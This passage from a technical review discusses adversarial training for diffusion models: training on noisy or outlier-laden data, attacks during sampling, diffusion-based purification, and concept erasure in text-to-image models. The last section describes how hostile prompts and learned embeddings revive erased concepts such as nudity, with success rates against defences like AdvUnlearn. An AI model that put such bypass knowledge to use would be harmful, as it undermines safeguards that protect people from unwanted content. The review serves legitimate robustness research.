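The noise-aware method clearly failed here, but the test was harsh. According to the paper's description, only 10% of the labels were correct when 90% of the images were noisy. Such labels are worse than random guesses, since reversing them all would make 90% correct. A test with 5% or 10% of the labels wrong would better reflect ordinary mistakes in sorting a dataset.

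The scores on clean data also suggest that this version of the method was weaker than the original. With no noisy images and correct labels, the method reduces to ordinary diffusion training, for which Daras and colleagues report an FID of 1.99, compared with 14.0 here. But the weaker starting point alone can't explain a difference of about 70 points at noise 0.1, so adversarial training has a real advantage when nobody can identify the noisy images.

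### How much information do newer methods need?

Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, removed the need to know the type or strength of the corruption. Their method needs one set of images labelled clean and another labelled corrupted. It relies on noise making a blurred photograph and a sharp one look the same once enough is added.

The method first trains a classifier to distinguish clean from corrupted images after adding various amounts of noise. For each corrupted image, it finds the lowest noise level at which the classifier can barely distinguish it from a clean image. The diffusion model then trains on that image only at higher noise levels. This way, the model can learn the layout of a scene from a badly blurred photograph without learning to generate blur.

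With 90% of the CIFAR-10 images blurred at the strongest level, training on all the images as if they were clean gave an FID of 45.32, training on only the clean 10% gave 8.79, and Ambient Omni gave 6.16. With a somewhat weaker blur, Ambient Omni's FID was 6.00. The method also improved results with JPEG compression.

People don't have to label which images are clean. For ImageNet, Daras and colleagues used an automatic measure of image quality and treated the top 10% as clean. Their largest model's FID, measured against held-out images, improved from 2.88 to 2.81. The gain is small, but it shows that rough automatic sorting can be good enough to use.

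Ambient Omni works less well when the damage affects broad patterns, as with colour shifts, fog or missing regions. Noise hides fine detail first, so hiding a change in overall colour takes so much noise that little useful information remains. *SFBD-OMNI* (2025) also argues that heavy noise can erase useful structure even in blurred images. It reports much lower FIDs than Ambient Omni at several strengths of blur when 10% of the images are clean.

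Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Dataloops*, improve the dataset as well as the model. They train a model as Ambient Omni does, use it to remove some of the noise from the training images, and then train again on the improved images. To keep the model from learning its own mistakes, they remove only part of the noise in each round and treat the resulting images as still noisy. They report better results than earlier methods, but found that too many rounds, or removing noise too quickly, can make the model worse.

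Some scientific datasets contain no clean images. *Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching* (Urbański, della Maggiora and Yakimovich, 2026) trains a generator from noisy images alone, with only one noisy version of each image. The model first learns to generate noisy images, then uses its own estimate of the score to correct for the noise. It can handle noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels or depends on brightness, but it needs the covariance of the noise in each training image, or measurements from which to calculate it. Microscopes and other instruments can sometimes supply this information, but photographs from the web usually lack it.

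Briglia's group compared their method only with the 2024 version for Gaussian noise. A comparison with Ambient Omni would be more useful, because Ambient Omni doesn't need to know the noise level and could use a small labelled sample or an automatic quality score. If it kept most of its advantage with such rough labels, adversarial training would be worth using on noisy data only when the data couldn't be sorted even roughly.

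### Outliers

A dataset can also contain outliers, images that do not belong in it. Briglia and colleagues tested outliers in their experiments with the tilted plane and the three Gaussian clusters. The outliers distorted the ordinary model's sampling paths, and some of its samples landed far from the real data. On the plane, the model also generated a faint extra cluster when trained on noisy data.

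With adversarial training, the paths were straighter and ended closer to the real data. The model kept the clusters separate but generated less variety within them. Briglia and colleagues showed this with plots, but did not measure the rate of outliers or repeat the test with images.

In *A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset*, Dao, Ta and colleagues (2024) did test outliers in image datasets. Their method uses optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another while moving the points as little as possible. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every training image, but the unbalanced version can leave some unmatched and add a penalty instead, so it tends to ignore images that are far from the rest.

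They built this into DDGAN, a hybrid of a diffusion model and a GAN that needs only a few sampling steps. When they mixed handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Share of digits in training data | FID, DDGAN | FID, optimal transport | Digits generated, DDGAN | Digits generated, optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.76 | 3.43 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8.81 | 4.37 | 4.1% | 1.7% |
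| 10% | 14.77 | 6.98 | 9.8% | 3.8% |

The advantage was smaller when the outliers resembled the real data. When 5% of the faces in a dataset were upside down, FID improved only from 6.48 to 5.99.

Noise makes outliers and real images look alike. Ambient Omni depends on this, but Dao and colleagues had to work around it, because a method that compares noisy images has trouble separating the two. They therefore matched the model's clean-image predictions with clean training images. With 5% digits, the final method had an FID of 4.37, compared with 6.94 for a version that compared noisy images.

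Optimal transport probably would not solve the problem when 90% of the images have Gaussian noise, because it depends on the bad images being rare and far from the good ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, while two unrelated images are typically about 39 apart, so each noisy image stays close to its clean original. The noisy images are also the majority, which makes the clean ones look like the exceptions.

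### Untested kinds of corruption

On real images, Briglia and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise that was independent from pixel to pixel, not blur, compression, missing regions, colour shifts or unrelated images mixed into the dataset. The penalty works by smoothing, so the results may not carry over to these other kinds of corruption. Blur removes fine detail, which more smoothing cannot restore. Colour shifts and noise that forms broad patches resemble the natural variation of photographs, and in the Gaussian calculation above, the adversarial search adds little pressure in those directions.

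They also leave datasets in which every image is noisy to future work. Their tests always included 10% clean images, from which the model may have learned what real texture looks like, even without labels. Without any clean images, it isn't obvious how the penalty could distinguish noise from fine texture. Repeating the CIFAR-10 test with 5%, 1% and no clean images would show how much the method depends on them.

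## How well do adversarially trained models withstand attacks during sampling?

An attacker who could alter an image partway through sampling might ruin the result. Briglia and colleagues tested such an attack on an ordinary DDPM and on a model trained with their smoothing penalty. It took about twice as many attacked steps to make the adversarially trained model's FID as bad as the ordinary model's. But the attack was not very strong, and FID is a poor measure of the damage.

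### How the attack works

At each attacked step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Predict the next image from the current noisy image xₜ, leaving out the fresh noise.
2. Add a little random noise to xₜ and predict the next image again.
3. Compute the gradient of the squared distance between the two predictions.
4. Move every value in xₜ by the full allowance in the direction that increases this distance.
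5. Continue sampling from the altered image.

The allowance is √(1 − αₜ), the standard deviation of the noise the sampler adds at that step. In the original DDPM, it falls from 0.14 at the start of sampling to 0.01 at the end. Briglia and colleagues chose it because a larger perturbation would give the image the wrong amount of noise for its step, and the sampler might fail for that reason alone.

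They tested three versions of the attack. The one-step version uses FGSM, as described above. The repeated version uses PGD, which takes 20 smaller steps within the same size limit. As printed, the PGD algorithm replaces the perturbation at each step instead of adding to it, so the final perturbation would be only a twentieth of the limit. This is probably a misprint, since the repeated attack did slightly more damage than the one-step attack.

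The third version repeats the attack but averages each gradient over five random draws of the sampler's noise. When a defence is random, an attacker who uses only one draw may find a perturbation that works only for that draw, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows how much this randomness can matter in purification, where a diffusion model cleans an image before a classifier receives it. With the purifier's noise held fixed, its corrections to slightly different versions of an image pointed in nearly the same direction, with a mean correlation of 0.93. When the noise varied, the corrections to a single image had a mean correlation of only 0.22.

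In Briglia and colleagues' attack, however, averaging can add little, because the attack covers only one sampling step. The sampler adds fresh noise after the network makes its prediction, so the noise's effect on the gradient averages to zero. Averaging would matter more in an attack that covered several steps, because the noise would then pass through the network.

### Results

These are the FIDs for different shares of attacked steps, out of 1,000:

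| Attack | Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Ordinary | 49.8 | 131.7 | 190.4 | 243.4 |
| One-step | Adversarially trained | 19.29 | 52.0 | 90.7 | 127.7 |
| Repeated | Ordinary | 55.7 | 134.5 | 200.3 | 248.1 |
| Repeated | Adversarially trained | 22.7 | 55.8 | 98.1 | 128.6 |
| Noise-averaged | Ordinary | 57.6 | 132.7 | 196.0 | 248.6 |
| Noise-averaged | Adversarially trained | 25.9 | 61.2 | 100.2 | 132.6 |

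Under all three attacks, the adversarially trained model with half its steps attacked scored about the same as the ordinary model with a quarter attacked. With all its steps attacked, it scored about the same as the ordinary model with half attacked.

With half the sampling steps attacked, Briglia and colleagues' model has an FID of 52.0. They judge that it still generates decent images at that level, and that generation fails for both models when 75% of the steps are attacked. "Decent" overstates the quality. An ordinary model trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images had an FID of 58.05 without any attack, and they treated that as a poor result.

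The 2025 version of the paper included the first two sets of results, and the noise-averaged attack was new in 2026. The stronger attacks did only slightly more damage than the one-step attack. Either the one-step attack is close to the worst case, or all three attacks share a weakness.

### Why a light attack improved the score

The paper does not name the dataset for this test, but it was almost certainly clean CIFAR-10. With a quarter of its steps attacked, the ordinary model scored 49.8. Ordinary DDPMs trained on noisy images scored worse than that without an attack, so the training images were probably clean. Bedrooms are unlikely because the adversarially trained model scored 57.13 on clean bedrooms even without an attack. That leaves CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The paper also plots Inception Scores under attack, on an axis that reaches 8. CIFAR-10 models can score that high, but none of the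 CelebA models scored above 2.7.

On clean CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model had an FID of 28.68 without an attack. The one-step attack on a quarter of the steps improved the FID to 19.29, and even the noise-averaged attack improved it to 25.9. The most likely reason is that the smoothing penalty removes texture and variety and the perturbations put some roughness back, so the two errors can partly cancel. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of the generated data by 3% to 11%. Random perturbations as large as the attack's, added at every step, would raise it by 41%.

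The score of 19.29 is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the results under heavier attack are more convincing. When applied at every step, the noise-averaged attack raised the ordinary model's FID by 241 points and the adversarially trained model's by 104. Without an attack, the ordinary model was far better, with an FID of 7.2. The adversarially trained model becomes the better choice only when the attack covers enough of the sampling steps, with the threshold somewhere below 25% of steps.

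FID also misses some kinds of damage. If an attack turned every dog into a cat and every cat into a dog, the overall distribution of images might hardly change.

### How strong is the attack?

Each perturbation in the attack is smaller than those the model trained on. At σₜ = 0.6, with the original DDPM's noise schedule, the attack moves each value by about 0.065, while training allowed up to about 0.39. But unlike in training, the perturbations come one after another, and the sampler carries their effects into later steps.

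The attack also has little information about which direction does the most harm. One sampling step removes only a small share of the noise, so almost any perturbation passes into the next image nearly unchanged. In the Gaussian example at σₜ = 0.6, the network's response changes the size of the displacement by only about 1%. The search then scores all directions almost equally, and its result depends mostly on its random start.

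The paper's appendix rewrites the attack's objective, the change in the next image, as the change in the noise prediction, which the search in training also increases. It treats the two objectives as equivalent, but for an ideal denoiser they can favour opposite perturbations. In the earlier patch of 100 pixels with one shared brightness, brightening every pixel changes the next image slightly more than brightening some pixels and darkening others. The mixed pattern changes the noise prediction more, but later steps would remove it as noise.

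The paper does not test random perturbations of the same size as a control, so it does not show how much the search contributes to the rise in FID. If random perturbations raised FID almost as much, the results would show tolerance of extra noise more than resistance to an attacker.

The Gaussian example shows how much an attack could gain by coordinating its steps. (This calculation is not from the paper.) Suppose the data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sampler uses the original DDPM's 1,000 steps, and the attack moves the value by the full allowance at every step. If each move is up or down at random, the standard deviation of the generated data rises to 1.41. If every move is up, the mean shifts by about 26. A real image could not shift that far, because pixel values have a limited range.

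The effect of an attack also depends on which steps it covers. The first 250 sampling steps contribute only 0.8 of that shift of 26, because later steps undo most of their effect, while the last 250 contribute about 10. The paper reports how many steps the attack covered but not which ones, so another team could attack the same share of steps and get quite different results.

### Attacks on the whole trajectory

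Many defences for classifiers looked strong until researchers designed attacks specifically for them. These adaptive attacks use everything known about the defence, including how it might mislead the attacker's search. For a diffusion model, an adaptive attack would choose the perturbations at all sampling steps together to do the most damage to the finished image.

Optimizing an attack against the finished image requires a gradient through the entire sampling run, which takes a lot of memory and computation but is feasible for short runs. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) adjusts the starting noise of a 30-step sampler until the finished image fools a classifier. With gradients through all 30 steps, about half the attempts succeeded, and the images changed only slightly. *DIA* (2025) attacks the process of converting an image back into noise for editing, and it also argues for targeting the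 accumulated changes along the path instead of a single noisy image.

An attack through 1,000 steps with fresh noise at each would be harder, and averaging over the noise would be important. An attacker could start with the last 50 or 100 steps. Another useful check is to compute perturbations on the ordinary model and apply them to the adversarially trained one. If these did more damage than perturbations computed on the adversarially trained model, the attack on that model would be relying on misleading gradients.

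The measurement could also be improved by having each model generate every image twice, with the same starting noise and the same fresh noise, once with the attack and once without. The distance between the two finished images would show how much the attack changed the image, and a separate measure of realism would show whether it made the image less realistic. The butterfly images from the earlier experiments would suit this test well, because Briglia and colleagues know exactly which part of a generated image is an error. They have released their code, so an independent team could run these tests on the same method.

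### Who could alter the intermediate images?

Normally, only the person or company running the sampler can change an unfinished image. In *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of threats to diffusion models, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe "gray-box" attackers who can extract the network's output at every step but don't have its weights. Briglia and colleagues' attack also requires the weights, to compute gradients, and the ability to change the image during sampling. Someone with that much control could replace the finished image instead. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the attack as a tool for analyzing sensitivity, not as a practical threat.

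Some attackers alter intermediate images, but they run the sampler themselves and aim to fool a separate classifier. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes an attack that queries the classifier during sampling and nudges the image toward one the classifier will mislabel. Adversarially training the diffusion model does not protect the classifier, because the attacker can use a different generator.

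In *DPAC*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) split each nudge into a part along the score and a part at right angles to it. They argue that the part along the score causes most of the harm to image quality. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, an existing attack with strong nudges had an FID of 69.37, while their method, which removes the part along the score, had an FID of 44.89. This suggests that a better attack for testing a generator's robustness would push along the score.

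### Can anyone guarantee the output?

Tests can only show that particular attacks fail, whereas a certified bound would cover every attack up to a given size. Randomized smoothing provides such a bound for classifiers, and *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extends the method to models whose outputs are images, text or sets. It guarantees a limit on how far the output can move, by a chosen measure of distance, when someone perturbs the input. Applying it to a diffusion model would take a lot of computation, because smoothing needs many runs of the model and each run takes many steps.

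A DDPM sampler already adds random noise, which gives it a weak guarantee of this kind. Altering an intermediate image has the same effect as altering the fresh noise from the step before, so the reasoning behind randomized smoothing applies. If 99% of a model's images normally contain a recognisable object, at least 91% will still contain one under attack, provided the perturbations have a total length of 1, measured in standard deviations of the fresh noise. But Briglia and colleagues' attack moves all 3,072 values by one standard deviation, which gives a length of 55 at a single step. The guarantee is useless against perturbations that large. It also holds for any denoiser, so it isn't a benefit of adversarial training.

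Other bounds apply to the distribution of generated images as a whole. Lee and colleagues show that the total squared size of the perturbations limits how far this distribution can shift, and, under further assumptions, how much FID can change. Mimikos-Stamatopoulos, Zhang and Katsoulakis (2024), in *Score-based generative models are provably robust*, prove that a small average error in the score leads to a small error in the generated distribution. Their bound includes a factor that grows with the steepest slope of the score:

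distance ≤ C · (1 + √(steepest slope)) · (starting error + score error)

Here C depends on the size of the space containing the data. The bound suggests one way that adversarial training could help, since the steepest slope of a smoother denoiser might be smaller. A usable guarantee would require calculating C and finding the steepest slope over all possible inputs, which is very hard for a large network. Even then, the bound would limit only the average damage, so a few images could still come out badly wrong.

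*Cert-LAS* (2026) argues that certification methods designed for small classifiers do not transfer directly to text-to-image models, because text-to-image models learn scores over high-dimensional, continuous data. Its own guarantee covers a hidden mark that proves who owns a model, not the content of the images.

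## What changes when the attack comes through an input image or a prompt?

Outsiders can rarely alter a half-finished image, but they can often supply the input. An attacker might submit an altered photograph to a classifier that uses a diffusion model to clean images before classifying them. Another might write a prompt that makes a text-to-image model generate something its developers tried to remove. Researchers have adapted adversarial training to both attacks, but the denoiser should respond differently to each because they enter at different points.

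### How adding noise can remove an attack

DiffPure is the best-known method for this kind of cleaning, which is called purification. It adds Gaussian noise to each image up to an early step, often step 100 of 1,000, and then runs the sampler back from there. The classifier needs no retraining.

The usual explanation, that the noise masks the attack, seems to be only partly true, based on a short calculation that does not come from any of the papers. Suppose an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 out of 255 brightness levels. At step 100 of the original DDPM schedule, the noise in each value is about five times as large as the change. But over all 3,072 values, the change has a length of about 10 standard deviations of the noise, so it is still easy to distinguish from the noise along its own direction. Reducing that length to one standard deviation would take so much noise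 (ᾱₜ of about 0.08) that little of the image would remain.

The denoiser therefore has to remove much of the perturbation itself, by treating it as noise. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out that DiffPure uses an ordinary diffusion model, which was never trained on attacked images. When they added more noise, DiffPure became more robust but less accurate on clean images.

Even successful purification may not restore the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small input changes and found that purifiers weaken or redirect a perturbation more often than they reverse it.

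### Why the early robustness figures fell

Computing exact gradients through a whole purification run takes a lot of memory, and the gradients vary with the random noise, so early tests used approximations. DiffPure's accuracy fell as the tests improved. Li and colleagues list these results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that change pixel values by up to 8 brightness levels. The third result comes from the method in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023).

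| Test | DiffPure's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gradient that ignores the purifier's effect | 81.40% |
| DiffPure's original test | 71.29% |
| *Robust Evaluation* | 51.13% |
| Full gradients, averaged over 20 random draws, 200 attack steps | 45.83% |

The weakest test assumes that the purifier barely changes an image. *Shared Vulnerabilities* explains that this assumption is reasonable for simple filters and JPEG compression, but not for diffusion models, which substantially alter even clean images.

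Li and colleagues found that more attack steps or more random draws did not lower the last figure. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that much of the remaining robustness came from randomness, which kept the attacker from finding the most damaging direction. When they gave the attacker the noise that the purifier adds at the start, a purifier with a DDIM sampler, which has no other randomness, lost almost all its robustness. A purifier with a DDPM sampler, which also adds noise during sampling, kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew that noise too.

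When purification is random, an attacker can also try the same image several times. If an attacked image fools the classifier after 10% of purifications, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65%. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that testing each attacked image only once underestimates this risk, and that averaging gradients can make an attack less effective.

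Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also found errors in the code that earlier studies had used to compute gradients. When they corrected the errors and purified each image several times, robustness fell below 17.19%. Taking a majority vote over the classifications of several purified copies restored some of it, but perturbations that shifted neighbouring pixels together reduced robustness to about zero even with the vote. This may be because a denoiser treats such a change as part of the image and leaves it in place, as in the earlier example of the evenly brightened patch.

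Some proposed improvements to DiffPure did badly under stronger tests. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) left the diffusion model unchanged and adjusted each attacked image to make it more probable under the model. One version of their loss also kept the clean-image estimates for the adjusted and attacked images close. They reported better robustness than earlier defences, but Li and colleagues measured robustness of only 13.28% when they tested the method with an attack of their own.

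### A path from attacked images to clean ones

Li and colleagues' method, ADBM, fine-tunes the diffusion model for purification. Let a be the attacker's change to the image. Purification starts from the attacked image with noise added up to some step T:

√ᾱ_T (x₀ + a) + σ_T ε

It should end at x₀, so the attack has to disappear along the way. At each step t in between, ADBM trains the denoiser on

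xₜ + cₜa, with cₜ = ᾱ_T σₜ² / (√ᾱₜ σ_T²)

The correct noise prediction is then ε + (cₜ/σₜ)a. If we write δ for (cₜ/σₜ)a, the input is xₜ + σₜδ and the target is ε + δ. This is the loss that Wang and colleagues used to reduce sampling errors, but with a different δ.

The formula for cₜ is needed because the sampler has no access to a. The formula makes a DDPM step with the correct clean-image estimate shrink the attack by the right amount. For T = 100, the input contains 95% of the attack at step 100, 26% at step 50 and none at step 0.

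In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used five steps of DDIM, which removes the attack more slowly. By the same reasoning, about 50% of the attack would remain at step 50, more than the denoiser was trained on at that noise level. This mismatch seems to matter little, because purifying in a single step, which avoids it, gave almost the same average robustness (52.8% against 53.5%).

To find a, the algorithm runs the denoiser once, passes the clean-image estimate to a classifier and changes a to raise the classifier's loss. It takes three PGD steps and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. It also keeps t and ε fixed during the search, so it does not have to average over random draws. Fine-tuning took 30,000 updates, about a tenth of the original training.

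Li and colleagues compared ADBM with DiffPure and with adversarially trained classifiers. Any method below that trained against attacks used only attacks that limit the largest change to any value. Attacks under the other two limits were not part of any method's training.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attack with limited largest change | Attack with limited sum of changes | Attack with limited overall length |
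|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained classifier on the familiar attack | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The classifier did far better against the attack it had trained on and far worse against the others. ADBM kept DiffPure's broader protection and added 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. The comparison with the classifier is less direct because Li and colleagues used what they considered the strongest test for each defense. They tested the classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the purifiers with averaged-gradient PGD.

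Attackers without access to gradients did much less damage. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ADBM's average accuracy against four such attacks was 93.21%, almost equal to its clean accuracy. DiffPure, which purifies images without adversarial training, reached 92.20%, so most of this protection came from purification itself.

The paper also proves that if ADBM's training loss reached zero, a single DDIM step would remove the attack perfectly. The loss can't reach zero on real images, because no denoiser can recover the exact noise, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

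### Keeping the attack compatible with Gaussian noise

Liu and colleagues mix the attack into the noise instead of adding it on top. A diffusion model expects Gaussian noise of a known strength, and an ordinary adversarial perturbation has neither the right distribution nor the right size. They solve the first problem with a rank-based mapping:

1. Sort the values of the perturbation from lowest to highest.
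2. Draw the same number of values from a standard Gaussian and sort them too.
3. Replace each perturbation value with the Gaussian value of the same rank.

For example, if the perturbation is (0.9, −0.1, 0.2) and the Gaussian values are −0.4, 0.1 and 1.3, the result is (1.3, −0.4, 0.1). The highest value is still first and the lowest is still second, but the numbers now come from a Gaussian.

If g is the mapped perturbation, the training input is

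√ᾱₜ x₀ + σₜ(√(1 − λₜ²) ε + λₜ g)

The two weights keep the total variance at σₜ², which solves the second problem. Here λₜ sets the share of adversarial noise and is unrelated to the penalty weight in Briglia and colleagues' method. The denoiser's target is the clean image x₀, which is equivalent to predicting the whole mixture of ε and g.

The attack makes up only a small part of the noise. At step 100, λₜ is about 0.09, so g supplies less than 1% of the noise variance. At steps nearer the clean image, λₜ rises to a limit of 0.3, or 9% of the variance. While λₜ is below that limit, the attack has the same effect as changing a typical pixel of the original image by about 4 brightness levels.

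The mapping makes the individual values Gaussian but preserves the arrangement that makes the perturbation adversarial. The mapping also protected the model's ability to generate images. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, FID was 5.19 with the mapping and 13.61 without it, compared with 3.50 after fine-tuning on ordinary noise.

As in ADBM, a fixed classifier supplies the gradient for the search, using the clean-image estimate from one run of the denoiser. Liu and colleagues tested the method with several diffusion models on CIFAR-10, against changes of up to 8 brightness levels:

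| Purifier | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Accuracy under attack, before | Accuracy under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.94% | 85.64% | 47.27% | 51.46% |
| DiffPure's model | 89.26% | 89.94% | 55.96% | 62.11% |
| EDM, a newer diffusion model | 86.43% | 86.33% | 62.50% | 66.41% |

Under a stronger attack with 200 steps, the accuracy of DiffPure's model fell to 48.93% without the extra training and 55.76% with it, so the training still improved accuracy by about seven points.

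Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew all the random noise in advance, which is evidence that the denoiser had become better at removing attacks and was not just making them harder to find.

On full-size ImageNet photographs, the method made almost no difference. Under the stronger attack, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels, accuracy rose from 35.31% to 35.83%, a difference of about five images in a test of 1,024.

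ADBM and Liu and colleagues' method both appeared in 2024, so they too predate Briglia and colleagues' work.

### Why the search needs a classifier

Wang and colleagues search for perturbations that raise the denoiser's own loss, but this kind of search hardly helped purification. When Li and colleagues removed the classifier from ADBM's search, average accuracy across the three attacks fell from 53.5% to 50.1%, close to DiffPure's 49.1%. Letting the noise or the step vary during the search lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

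Liu and colleagues found the same pattern. Their DDPM purifier scored 47.27% under attack before fine-tuning. Training on perturbations that raised the denoising error lowered the score to 46.97%, while training on perturbations that misled the classifier raised it to 51.46%. Fine-tuning on ordinary noisy images left the score at 47.27%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

A small error in a clean-image estimate can change its category even when a larger error elsewhere might not. Training with the classifier focuses on the errors that matter for classification. Both groups found that the improved purifiers also protected networks other than the classifier used in training.

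### Earlier and later purifiers

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, had already trained purifiers adversarially, but theirs were a GAN and an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Their method perturbs the image with FGSM, damages the result with random noise and missing patches, and trains the purifier to repair it. The loss is the purifier's original loss plus a classification loss:

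L_original + 0.1 · L_classification

A fixed classifier supplies the gradient. The original loss, as printed for the GAN, compares the repaired image with the attacked one. Only the classification term directly penalizes an attack that survives purification, because its target is the correct label.

Adversarial training raised the GAN purifier's CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85%, with 90.62% accuracy on clean images. These figures look better than ADBM's but come from a different test. DiffPure scored 70.64% in the same test as the GAN purifier, far above its accuracy under later attacks.

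Lin and colleagues also tried a diffusion model but found it too slow. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN. The method from Liu and colleagues and ADBM both avoid most of this computation because their searches run the denoiser once instead of running the whole purification. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), Lin's group instead kept the diffusion model unchanged and used a robust classifier to guide each sampling step.

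Newer methods can learn the path from attacked to clean images without adding Gaussian noise. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) attacks each training image, then trains a network on points along the straight line from the attacked version to the clean one. The network learns to predict the clean image minus the attacked image, which gives the direction and distance to move. The attacks range from almost zero to full strength, so the network also learns to leave clean images nearly unchanged.

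This version works well when the attacker does not know about the purifier. When the attacker knows everything, Collaert and colleagues report that robustness falls sharply for all purifiers, including their own. A variant that uses random noise was more robust than existing methods in that setting.

*FMVP* (2026), a video purifier, first replaces parts of the video with Gaussian noise because a network trained on a direct path may also learn to copy parts of the attack into its output. *DBLP* (2025) keeps ADBM's noisy path but applies it to compressed images and trains a consistency model to follow it in fewer steps.

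In *NADD*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) improve purification by using more noise and a correction that keeps the result close to the input. They report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet, about two points above the previous best, under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4 brightness levels. Li and colleagues found AutoAttack weaker than averaged-gradient PGD against purifiers, so this score is not comparable with the 35.83% that Liu and colleagues measured.

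### Removing a concept from a text-to-image model

In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a denoiser uses those numbers to guide each prediction. Concept erasure fine-tunes the model to stop generating a particular concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style, but attackers can often find unusual prompts that bring the concept back.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, built their defence, AdvUnlearn, on an existing erasure method called ESD. Let ε̂(xₜ, c) be the noise prediction for prompt c, ε̂₀ the prediction of the original model before erasure, and ∅ an empty prompt. ESD trains the model to predict

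ε̂₀(xₜ, ∅) − η · (ε̂₀(xₜ, c) − ε̂₀(xₜ, ∅))

The expression in brackets is the effect of the prompt, and η sets how strongly to reverse it. If one value of the original prediction is 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with the concept, the target with η = 1 is −0.1.

AdvUnlearn has two levels:

- **The search** looks for a prompt c* near c that makes the erased model's prediction as close as possible to the original model's prediction for the concept.
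- **The training** changes the model's weights to lower the ESD loss for c*.

As in Briglia and colleagues' method, the search and the training use different losses, so this is not a pure min-max problem.

### Why image quality fell, and what restored it

Zhang and colleagues first applied adversarial training to ESD without any other changes. They measured the share of hostile prompts that brought nudity back and the FID of images from ordinary prompts:

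| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Component trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adversarial training made attacks less successful but worsened FID by more than eight points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FID worsened because the ESD loss targets the unwanted concept and does nothing to preserve other images.

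The training target may have added to the damage. As printed, the loss replaces c with c* everywhere, including in the original model's prediction. An adversarial prompt that makes the erased model generate nudity again might make the original model generate something else, and training would then push the erased model away from that other content too. The paper does not test this explanation.

AdvUnlearn restores quality by adding a second term to the training loss:

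γ · ‖ε̂(xₜ, c̃) − ε̂₀(xₜ, c̃)‖²

Here c̃ is an ordinary prompt, and the term penalizes any change from the original model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues used 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", after using a language model to remove any related to the concept. They set γ to 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

Training the denoiser with this term brought FID back to 19.88 but lost more than two-thirds of the gain in robustness. Training the text encoder instead worked much better, lowering attack success to 21.13% with a similar FID. The term was essential there too, because applying ESD alone to the text encoder blocked almost every attack but ruined the images.

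A text encoder has fewer weights than the denoiser, and developers can reuse it in related models. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the adversarially trained encoder lowered attack success from 95.74% to 16.20%. In DreamShaper, a less closely related model, attack success fell only from 90.14% to 61.27%.

AdvUnlearn did better on an artist's style and on objects. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, and FID stayed within 1.4 points of the original model's. But a different attack, which uses a learned set of numbers in place of a word, succeeded 28% of the time for Van Gogh and 36% for churches. These numbers can take any value, so the attacker has many more options than with real words.

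### Newer work on concept removal

Training only the text encoder leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, so the denoiser can still generate the concept if an attacker bypasses the encoder. *VisualErase* (2026) describes attacks that recover erased concepts without using text. It argues that robust erasure has to change how the model generates the concept visually, not just block the words that trigger it.

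Later methods also search for hostile inputs during training. *STEREO* (2025) alternates between finding a new way to revive the erased concept and erasing it again. *AEGIS* (2026) argues that erasure is fragile because earlier methods chose a poor training target, often based on a single word such as "nudity", so it makes the target itself adversarial. It also adjusts the gradients to protect unrelated concepts without needing a set of ordinary prompts.

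Robustness still conflicts with ordinary use. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) tested attacks that start from partly generated images or add noise during sampling. After STEREO was used to erase a concept, a classifier recognized only about 52% of unrelated concepts in the generated images, compared with 81.1% for the paper's own method. With that method, the attacks brought back the erased concept in fewer than 10% of cases.

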